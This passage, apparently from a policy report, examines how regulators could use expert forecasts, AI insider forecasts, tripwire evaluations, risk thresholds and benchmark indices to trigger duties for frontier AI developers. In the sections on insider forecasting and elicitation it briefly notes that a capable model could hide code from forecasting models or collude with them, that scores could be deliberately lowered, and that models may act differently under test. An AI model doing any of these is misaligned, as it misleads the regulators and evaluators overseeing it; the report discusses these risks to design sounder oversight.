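Across all the resolved questions, taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasters. But the median did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, a regulator should compare any expert forecast with the trend before relying on it.

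A later study asked about abilities closer to the dangerous ones that concern regulators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. When the researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it had already reached that level. A regulator that had used the median to schedule a review would have held it at least five years late.

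The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about once a month. The panel had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy when the Institute announced it (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's test by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

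On 8 May, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase that experts expected by the end of December. The same experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, and superforecasters' was 2028. If the 80% horizon doubled every 129 days, as METR estimated for the 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours by about the end of October 2026.

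Researchers can also report survey results in misleading ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in an early question what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose that description would answer 23%, while giving almost no chance to a majority choosing it. The Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence also depends on what panellists will believe. Experts give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

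### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters erred in the other direction in predicting how much AI would help people do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

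| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Superforecasters were the most accurate group and virologists the least, but the groups were small and the gaps between them were uncertain.

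The two biology studies are consistent, because a model can answer troubleshooting questions as well as a team of virologists without enabling a novice to grow cells and assemble DNA. Experts in these studies expected the high test score too late and the practical help too early. A regulator relying on their forecasts would have had a miss on the virology test, if that score were the capability threshold, and a false alarm on the laboratory trial. Regulators therefore can't correct for past errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction. They would need a separate record of forecast accuracy for each kind of question, and that record is still very short for practical help with dangerous tasks.

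### Forecasts of harm

Capability forecasts can usually be checked within a few years by running a test, but forecasts of serious harm seldom can. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median estimate of the chance of such an event by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it occurs by 2050, will occur by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, so regulators may learn little about the experts' accuracy from this forecast for many years.

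Forecasts of rarer disasters are nearly impossible to score. In the biosecurity survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. If the true risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 86%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be 47%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the higher figure is five times as large.

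A good record on short-term questions does not solve this problem. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Similarly, Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% for 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. The middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

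Forecasts of harm can still help a regulator decide which abilities to monitor. Participants in the laboratory study gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of those with language models succeeded. These estimates suggest that a repeat of the trial would be a useful trigger for a review. The biosecurity experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if developers also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

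### The forecasts that EU developers must make

Developers know their own training plans, which outside experts have to guess. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must use that knowledge to make forecasts. The Code's safety chapter, drafted by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, requires each signatory with a model in the stricter class to write a framework that divides systemic risks into tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The tiers must be quantifiable and include at least one that the company's models have not reached, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

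Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It must do this for every systemic risk for which it has defined tiers. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other providers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

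These estimates can reach the regulator early. A signatory to the Code must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. If the company in the example has signed the Code and decides on its training run in early January, the Office should have the forecast by late February, before training starts and more than six months before the September release.

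The forecast has few consequences under the Code. Safeguards become necessary when a model reaches a tier, regardless of when the company expected it to. A forecast can bring forward a review, because signatories must reassess their framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe it will become inadequate. One such ground is that a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. Otherwise, they must reassess the framework every 12 months and consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. Neither the forecast nor the review changes the model's legal class. The Code also accepts that companies' plans may change, so a missed forecast does not by itself show that a company broke its commitments.

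### Pooling developers' forecasts

The AI Office chairs a taskforce that helps signatories apply the Code. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, when the Office set up the taskforce. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed the Code. In March 2026, the taskforce discussed pooling anonymised forecasts from providers twice a year.

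The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the idea since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) and *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describe the next meeting, on 17 July, without mentioning the idea. According to both, the safety discussion covered monitoring models after release and clauses that let a provider change its approach when competitors release potentially unsafe models.

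Pooling developers' forecasts about their own models can understate the chance that at least one developer will reach a given capability tier. Suppose five developers each see a 20% chance that their own models will reach the tier within a year. The median forecast is 20%, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer reaches the tier is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The true figure is probably lower because developers use similar methods and tend to advance together. A regulator worried about the first dangerous model should therefore ask each developer when any company will reach the tier, as well as when its own models will. The developers would also need a common definition of the tier, since each writes its own framework.

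A developer may be more candid if anonymity prevents competitors from learning its plans from the forecast. But if the AI Office also receives only the pooled result, it cannot calculate a Brier score for each company or give more weight to companies with better records. Updates twice a year would also be slow, since time horizons grow about 2.7-fold in six months on METR's trend.

### What developers have published

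The public can see little of what developers have forecast under the measure, because developers are only required to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only when this is necessary to reduce risks. A company may therefore have given the AI Office an estimate without publishing it.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges "uncertainty over which capabilities may emerge and when". The sections on dangerous capabilities and evaluation set out tests and risk levels but no dates. Microsoft tests its most advanced models for leading indicators, such as scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering, at several stages of development and at least every six months. These tests can provide early warning about a model that already exists or is in training, but they do not estimate when a future model will reach a higher risk level.

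The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The page has no heading for timelines, though an estimate could appear under another heading. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses the Code's terminology and notes that better cyber skills make cyberattacks more likely without much affecting the risk of biological weapons. This difference supports the Code's requirement for a separate estimate for each risk, because a single date for "dangerous AI" would combine abilities that may arrive years apart.

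METR (2025) gives developers an example framework that includes estimates of when models may reach higher tiers. A model reaches the tier for AI research when it can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts at least 40 hours. A developer whose best model can do this for 12-hour projects could use the trend described earlier to forecast reaching the tier in about six to nine months, provided that performance on its projects followed the same trend as on METR's tasks. The AI Office could compare such forecasts with outcomes to learn which developers' forecasts to trust.

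### Forecasts by AI systems with inside access

Developers know the most about their plans but have a stake in the forecasts, while outside experts are more independent but know less. Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that AI systems make the forecasts using inside information. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting models, based on different frontier models, and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecasting model would estimate the chances of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. If the risk exceeded a set level, developers would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an audit. They could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

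This would require a developer above a compute or capability threshold to get authorisation for training runs and releases whose forecast risk exceeded a specified level, even if no test had shown a dangerous ability. No provision in the EU or California laws uses a forecast as a trigger in this way.

Each question would be conditional, meaning that it asks how likely a disaster is if a developer takes a particular step. Abaluck's worked example specifies five things:

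- **Condition:** OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 for general use through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.
- **Outcome:** a biological incident involving AI kills at least one million people.
- **Deadline:** 1 June 2029.
- **Scope:** deaths anywhere in the world count.
- **Cause:** the incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially.

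Before regulators rely on the system, Abaluck wants to validate it on events that happen more often. Forecasting models with inside information should first outperform public forecasts of, for example, release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They should then predict outcomes related to catastrophic risk, including less-than-disastrous security incidents and how much one AI model can speed up the training of another. In both cases, they should also outperform superforecasters or prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Until the models match superforecasters, Abaluck would supplement the models' estimates with less frequent human estimates.

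The main evidence that AI systems might be able to make such forecasts comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores their forecasts of real events and adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a Brier score of 0.131, while GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101 (lower is better). In Abaluck's analysis of results up to 2026, the best models are about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters.

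That comparison with people is indirect because humans answered only the July 2024 questions. Abaluck therefore links the two periods through models that took part in both. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.015 better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet over their six shared rounds, and Abaluck uses this gap to put the results on one scale. To avoid rewarding lucky models, the analysis also picks each round's best model using only results from earlier rounds. The improvement since 2024 remains statistically significant.

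Other evidence from the same period is less favourable to AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in four quarterly tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI systems trailed professional forecasters by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these results don't show that the gap widened. The post also argues against relying on studies that test AI systems on past events, because information about the outcomes can leak into the test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes a summary that made superforecasters seem "bullish" about AI overtaking them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because its business is superforecasting.

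All these results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may forecast better. They also come from public information, so they do not show how much forecasts would improve with access to a developer's records.

### Rare events and the unset threshold

A model that forecasts frequent events well may not forecast disasters well. It could learn from hundreds of past releases how long developers take to finish a product, but no release has yet led to a million deaths. The Brier score also barely penalizes a model for underestimating a small risk. If the true risk is 1.5% and the model forecasts 0.3%, its expected score is worse by (0.012)², or about 0.00014. An error in the forecast of a common event could easily change the score by more, even though the error about the disaster matters far more. Regulators could give disasters more weight in the score, but they would still have almost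 no outcomes to score.

A risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but Abaluck leaves any lower threshold for pausing development to separate analysis. Regulators would also need a rule for combining risks, such as using the largest one, though this can understate the total risk. If three independent disasters each have a 4% chance, the largest risk is 4% but the chance of at least one is about 11.5%. A 5% threshold would then trigger a pause if regulators used the combined chance, but not if they used the largest risk.

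### Incentives to shade a forecast

A developer may report a later date or a lower probability if a candid answer would bring more scrutiny. Suppose the example company believes there is a 40% chance that its new model will exceed a risk tier but reports 20%. Its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. That is a small penalty compared with a delay, and the company doesn't face even that under the Code, which doesn't require anyone to score its forecasts. Some developers may exaggerate instead, since the prospect of powerful models can attract investors. Forecasts about competitors can also be self-serving if a company uses them to justify weaker safeguards of its own.

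If AI systems made the forecasts, the developer would no longer directly control the results but would still control much of the evidence. Staff could keep worrying results out of their research notes, and a sufficiently capable model could hide code from the forecasting models or collude with them. Abaluck proposes audits of the records, heavy penalties for deliberate concealment, and several forecasting models whose identities the developers do not know. The forecasting models would run without outside network access and would release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. These restrictions would also protect trade secrets. Abaluck doubts that anyone can entirely prevent AI models from hiding information, so the forecasts should allow for that possibility.

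### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast can prove wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster gives the example company's model an 8% chance of causing a major attack, the regulator demands safeguards, and no attack follows. The forecast may look like a false alarm even if it prevented the attack. Some members of the Institute's panel considered a similar effect when they forecast catastrophes, expecting smaller warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population.

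Conditional questions solve part of the problem. Suppose a forecast was 8% "if the company releases the model without safeguards". If the company adds safeguards, the condition is not met, so the forecast should not count as wrong, but its accuracy can't be checked. If regulators block every release above a certain risk level, they will see outcomes only for forecasts below that level. They could learn whether events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but not whether the high forecasts that stopped releases were accurate.

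Conditioning a forecast on a model being released without safeguards can also distort the estimate. A careful company would probably release a model that way only if its tests had found little danger, so a forecaster may give a low risk. The risk would be higher if the company released the same model without safeguards because it was in a hurry. A regulator needs to know how much its own intervention would change the risk, and Abaluck agrees that a forecast of that change would be more useful in principle. But that forecast depends heavily on the details of the intervention, so Abaluck settles for conditional forecasts, which can show that some action is needed but not which one.

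Regulators can reduce these problems by also asking about results that their intervention would not change. In the example, they could ask in January what share of the software attacks the finished model will complete in a secure test in June. The company can run that test even if the regulator delays the release, so the forecast can still be checked. By checking such forecasts for many models, regulators could learn how far to trust forecasts of dangerous abilities, including those that led them to act. They would still have to judge separately how likely each ability is to cause harm.

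## Evaluations as triggers

An evaluation can show what a model does without a forecast, but only once there is a model to test. In the running example, the company can test its finished model in June, three months before release. It can get an earlier warning by testing checkpoints during training, if the tests detect signs of the dangerous ability before the model has fully acquired it.

### From a path to harm to a legal duty

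*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) builds on if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has a particular capability, called a tripwire, the developer must delay development or release until particular safeguards are in place. AI companies have made these commitments voluntarily, but a law could also use tripwires to trigger duties.

A regulator could build a trigger for the example company in six steps:

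1. Describe a path to harm. A criminal group uses the model to shut down a power company's network.
2. Identify the ability this requires. The model must complete a whole attack, from finding an unknown flaw to controlling the network. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it completes 40% of a set of test attacks.
3. Choose a precursor. A model has to find unknown flaws in single programs before it can complete such attacks.
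4. Design a test. Once a checkpoint shows the precursor, the company gives it, and every later checkpoint, 200 simulated attacks to carry out on an isolated network.
5. Set a pass mark, the score at which the trigger fires. A safety margin puts it well below 40%.
6. Attach a duty. If a checkpoint reaches the pass mark, the model enters the stricter class, and the company must protect it against theft and restrict access to its cyber abilities before release.

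Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangerous abilities that have a plausible path to harm, may emerge fairly soon and are clear enough to test. The ability must also carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because banks could use the same AI to improve their defences after the first incidents. Finally, the safeguards must be hard to put in place. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, and a regulator has little reason to wait for a test result.

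Karnofsky offers six candidate capabilities as a starting point for discussion. An AI could guide a non-expert through producing a chemical or biological weapon, or greatly strengthen a state's chemical or biological weapons programme. It could strengthen a state's cyber operations, or greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable security flaws. The other two capabilities are making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

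Each tripwire comes with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are expensive, so developers can start with cheaper tests of skills the model would need. A model that fails these would probably fail the limit evaluation. If a model passes the limit evaluation, no practical test remains that could show it to be safe, and Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability.

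### Deriving the threshold from an acceptable risk

Someone still has to justify the 40%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Other industries already use such thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For each nuclear plant, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

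To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, the regulator needs a risk model that connects a model's abilities to the harm. A very simple one for the example is:

R = n × s × d

The expected number of attacks a year that cause more than $1 billion in damage is R = n × s × d, where n is the number of groups that would use the model to attempt an attack each year, s is the share of attacks the model can complete, and d is the chance that a completed attack does that much damage. When R is small, it is close to the chance of at least one such attack in a year. Suppose n is 50, d is one in 2,000 and the regulator accepts a risk of 1% a year. The risk reaches 1% when s is 40%, so 40% becomes the capability threshold.

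This result depends on d, which is a guess. If d is one in 500, the threshold falls to 10%. If d is one in 5,000, the risk reaches 1% only when the model completes every attack. Safeguards that keep half of the groups from using the model raise the threshold from 40% to 80%.

Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a strict risk limit gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. They argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the decision requires weighing harms against benefits for all of society.

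### Precursors and the safety margin

*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform a dangerous action. The paper proposes arranging these skills in zones that lead from basic abilities to an unacceptable risk. Developers would tell a government body, such as the EU's AI Office, as soon as they found a precursor, and the body would handle the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the danger. In the example, a model that found unknown flaws could trigger a notification, and one that completed some of the simulated attacks could trigger the heavier duties.

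If a precursor is truly necessary, a model without it cannot have the dangerous ability. A model with it may still be far from dangerous. The regulator therefore also needs a pass mark on the attack test itself, and the safety margin has to cover three things:

pass mark = dangerous score − gain from better elicitation − growth before the next test − sampling error

Suppose an attacker with better prompts and tools could add 10 percentage points to the company's result, and the score could grow by another 10 points before the next test. With 200 simulated attacks, a model with a true success rate of 20% has less than a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below 15%, so a margin of 5 points is enough to allow for sampling error. Subtracting these three margins from 40% gives a pass mark of 40 − 10 − 10 − 5 = 15%.

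On the example curve with L∞ = 1.70, reaching 40% takes about 5.8 times as much compute as reaching 15%. If the checkpoints followed that curve, the model would reach 15% about 11 days into its four-month training run and 40% after about nine weeks. A company that tested every 30 days would have nearly five weeks between the alarm and the dangerous score. If it tested only the finished model, it would have no warning before the model reached that score.

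Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that nobody can robustly justify relying on a gap between precursor abilities and dangerous ones. A precursor and a dangerous ability may appear together because both depend on some third factor, and a model could go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. Researchers also lack good methods for showing that one ability must come before another. Few cases are as clear as basic programming, which will probably precede writing code with hidden back doors.

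The experiments with fine-tuning and internal precursors found gaps, but only in small models or on ordinary tests, and some gaps were short. They show that a gap can exist, but a regulator would still have to measure it for each dangerous ability. The assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for models that cause harm on their own. Experts can study what human attackers would try, but a model might find a route that needs none of the skills on the list.

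Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They think development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. They say many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version of this rule could halt frontier development immediately. A regulator who found that too drastic could still make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and respond to a weak justification by requiring a wider safety margin or more frequent tests.

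### How soon a set of tests detects the danger

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) calculate how a gap in testing affects the warning of dangerous abilities. They place these abilities on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never give false positives. The testers' estimate is the most severe danger that any test has detected, so it can be lower than the true level but never higher.

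If testing is equally sensitive along the scale, the chance of missing that a model has crossed a threshold is:

P(miss) = e^(−k(y − y\*))

Here y is the model's true level of danger, y\* is the threshold and k is the detection rate. For a model one level above the threshold, the chance of a miss is 14% if k is 2 and 61% if k is 0.5.

The model separates two failures, biased estimates and late detection. A biased estimate puts the danger too low, which leaves people unprepared. With constant testing, the shortfall settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for the stronger tests and two levels for the weaker ones. Late detection means testers notice a crossing only after models have moved well past the threshold. The table shows results for a threshold at level 5, with danger rising by one level per time step. In the last two rows, testing almost stops above level 6.

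| Testing | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6 | About 40% | 1.3 steps |

If the threshold lies in the range with almost no testing, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, however good the easier tests are. Testing only for the most severe dangers can eventually detect the crossing, but the estimate is far too low until then, and detection comes about one step later. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

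These numbers are illustrative, and real dangers do not lie on one scale, but a regulator can use the numbers to think about delay. If models gained one level every four months, a delay of 1.5 steps would be six months, most of the lead time in the example. Bova and colleagues also point out that a prompt detection can be wasted if a company close to a deadline dismisses it as a false positive and looks for evidence to support that view.

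### A benchmark index for the EU's stricter class

A trigger can also use general ability, as Article 51 of the AI Act requires. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining a model's scores on several benchmarks into one index and comparing the result with that of a reference model that the regulator chooses. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the paper in October 2025 as an external study that does not represent the Commission's position.

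Hobbhahn and colleagues calculate a model's index from its scores on four benchmarks. They write each score as a number from 0 to 1, multiply it by the benchmark's weight, add up the results and subtract 5.25. To get the weights, they ran 33 models on the benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation among models.

MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge, GPQA-diamond tests difficult science, MATH level 5 tests hard mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. As an example, the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. The table gives the weights and compares GPT-4o with Mistral Large.

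| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5% | 69.7% |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 43.9% | 41.9% |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 47.6% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2% | 86.6% |
| Index | – | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For Mistral Large, the sum is 1.81 + 1.37 + 1.28 + 1.71 − 5.25, or about 0.94 with unrounded weights. Mistral Large falls just short of the reference model, although it is clearly better at mathematics. If it had matched GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond, where the two differ by two percentage points, it would have entered the stricter class.

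To test the index, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to the scores, and the order of the models changed little. The smallest errors they added had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points per benchmark, which moves the index by about 0.13. With errors of that size, Mistral Large would score above 0.99 about a third of the time. The index therefore separates strong models from weak ones well but is unreliable for models near the threshold, where a regulator would need repeated tests or a margin around the threshold.

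The study suggests testing in tiers to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests. Other models would then take GPQA-diamond and the mathematics test, and testing would stop for any that scored below 40% on the first and below 45% on the second. The regulator would update the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

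Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions what such an index measures. Kearns applied the same statistical method to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, mostly tests of reasoning. The main component explained at least 73% of the variation in scores and rose with the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that the method treats a model's size as an ability. If this is also true of the EU proposal, a regulator who adopted the index because compute is a poor measure of ability would still be measuring something similar to compute.

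The study's own results show that the index captures more than size. Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, although the Llama model has more than five times as many parameters. Kearns's alternative accounts for size and measurement error separately and finds several distinct abilities. One of them, keeping track of changes over multiple steps, appeared mostly in the largest models. The alternative also predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and all the tasks came from one benchmark collection. The thesis gives regulators a good reason to look at separate abilities as well as the total, but it does not offer a ready replacement for the index.

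Even a perfect index of general ability would not measure danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model below the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the index proposal, would add a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. The more expensive tests would apply only to models that passed a capability threshold or that developers intended for high-risk areas. But many safety benchmarks are very narrow, and some contain unreliable questions written by AI models.

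### High biology scores and novices in a laboratory

A model's score on a biology test can be a poor measure of the harm a regulator wants to prevent. By mid-2025, leading language models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and Active Site chose models with high scores on such tests for its trial with novices. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this trial, four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

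The models did help with some of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference was just short of statistical significance, but it was larger and significant among participants who attended nearly every session. More people with language models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

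This result does not prove that the models gave no help, because so few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval does make a very large average effect unlikely for these models and users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since users with newer models, better tools or more experience could do better.

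The trial also suggests why strong test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In molecular cloning, the models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. About 40% of the participants who could use language models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

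This trial is close to one of Karnofsky's limit evaluations, although participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. It is too slow to serve as the trigger for each new model. The work began in June 2025 and the results appeared about eight months later, in February 2026, which is as long as the whole lead time in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models before the laboratory sessions ended. Regulators could still use occasional trials to check whether the faster tests predict how much a model helps in practice, and adjust the pass marks accordingly.

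Developers have to decide sooner. Anthropic has a lower threshold for models that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and a higher one for models that can help with novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. This does not contradict the trial, both because the trial used models more than a year older and because a company can treat a threshold as reached as a precaution, before anyone has proved that novices would succeed.

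In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A result below the threshold applies only to the model tested, and the next model could improve by more than the safety margin allows. Novel weapons are also especially hard to test for, because there may be no known procedure to divide into steps and no human result to compare with.

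Anthropic's releases show that a duty can depend on who uses a model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. A regulator could likewise require restrictions on the dangerous ability without keeping the whole model off the market.

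### Weak elicitation

In the benchmark study, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored −2.66 on the index, third from last among the 33 models, because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the error and present their table only as a demonstration. Had the index been used as a regulatory trigger, this error would have kept a capable model out of the stricter class. Testers can catch this kind of error by counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones and repeating the test with a higher token limit.

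A developer could also deliberately lower its model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify the test procedure in detail, ban training on the test questions and use the regulator's own result if it was substantially higher with the same methods. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because these make a model look weak to customers. That incentive works for general benchmarks but much less well for tests of whether a model can help with weapons, where a low score may be good publicity.

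How much elicitation is enough depends on how the harm would come about. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more freedom than users have, including access to versions without safety training and permission to fine-tune them. If testers with these advantages fail, ordinary users will probably fail too. For harm that a model might cause on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and nobody knows how to show that they have. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

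### Saturated tests and improvement after release

Most evaluations in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks they represented. Karnofsky considers this acceptable while models fail them, because failure on an easy test is reassuring. Once models pass, their results are weak evidence of whether they are dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test, so that test can no longer provide reassurance about the strongest models.

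A regulator therefore needs a harder test ready before the old one saturates. It should run both on the same models for a while, because a score of 15% on the new test may represent a different level of danger from 15% on the old one. If no harder test is ready in time, the regulator must either assume that the danger is present or leave the model in the lighter class without evidence that it belongs there.

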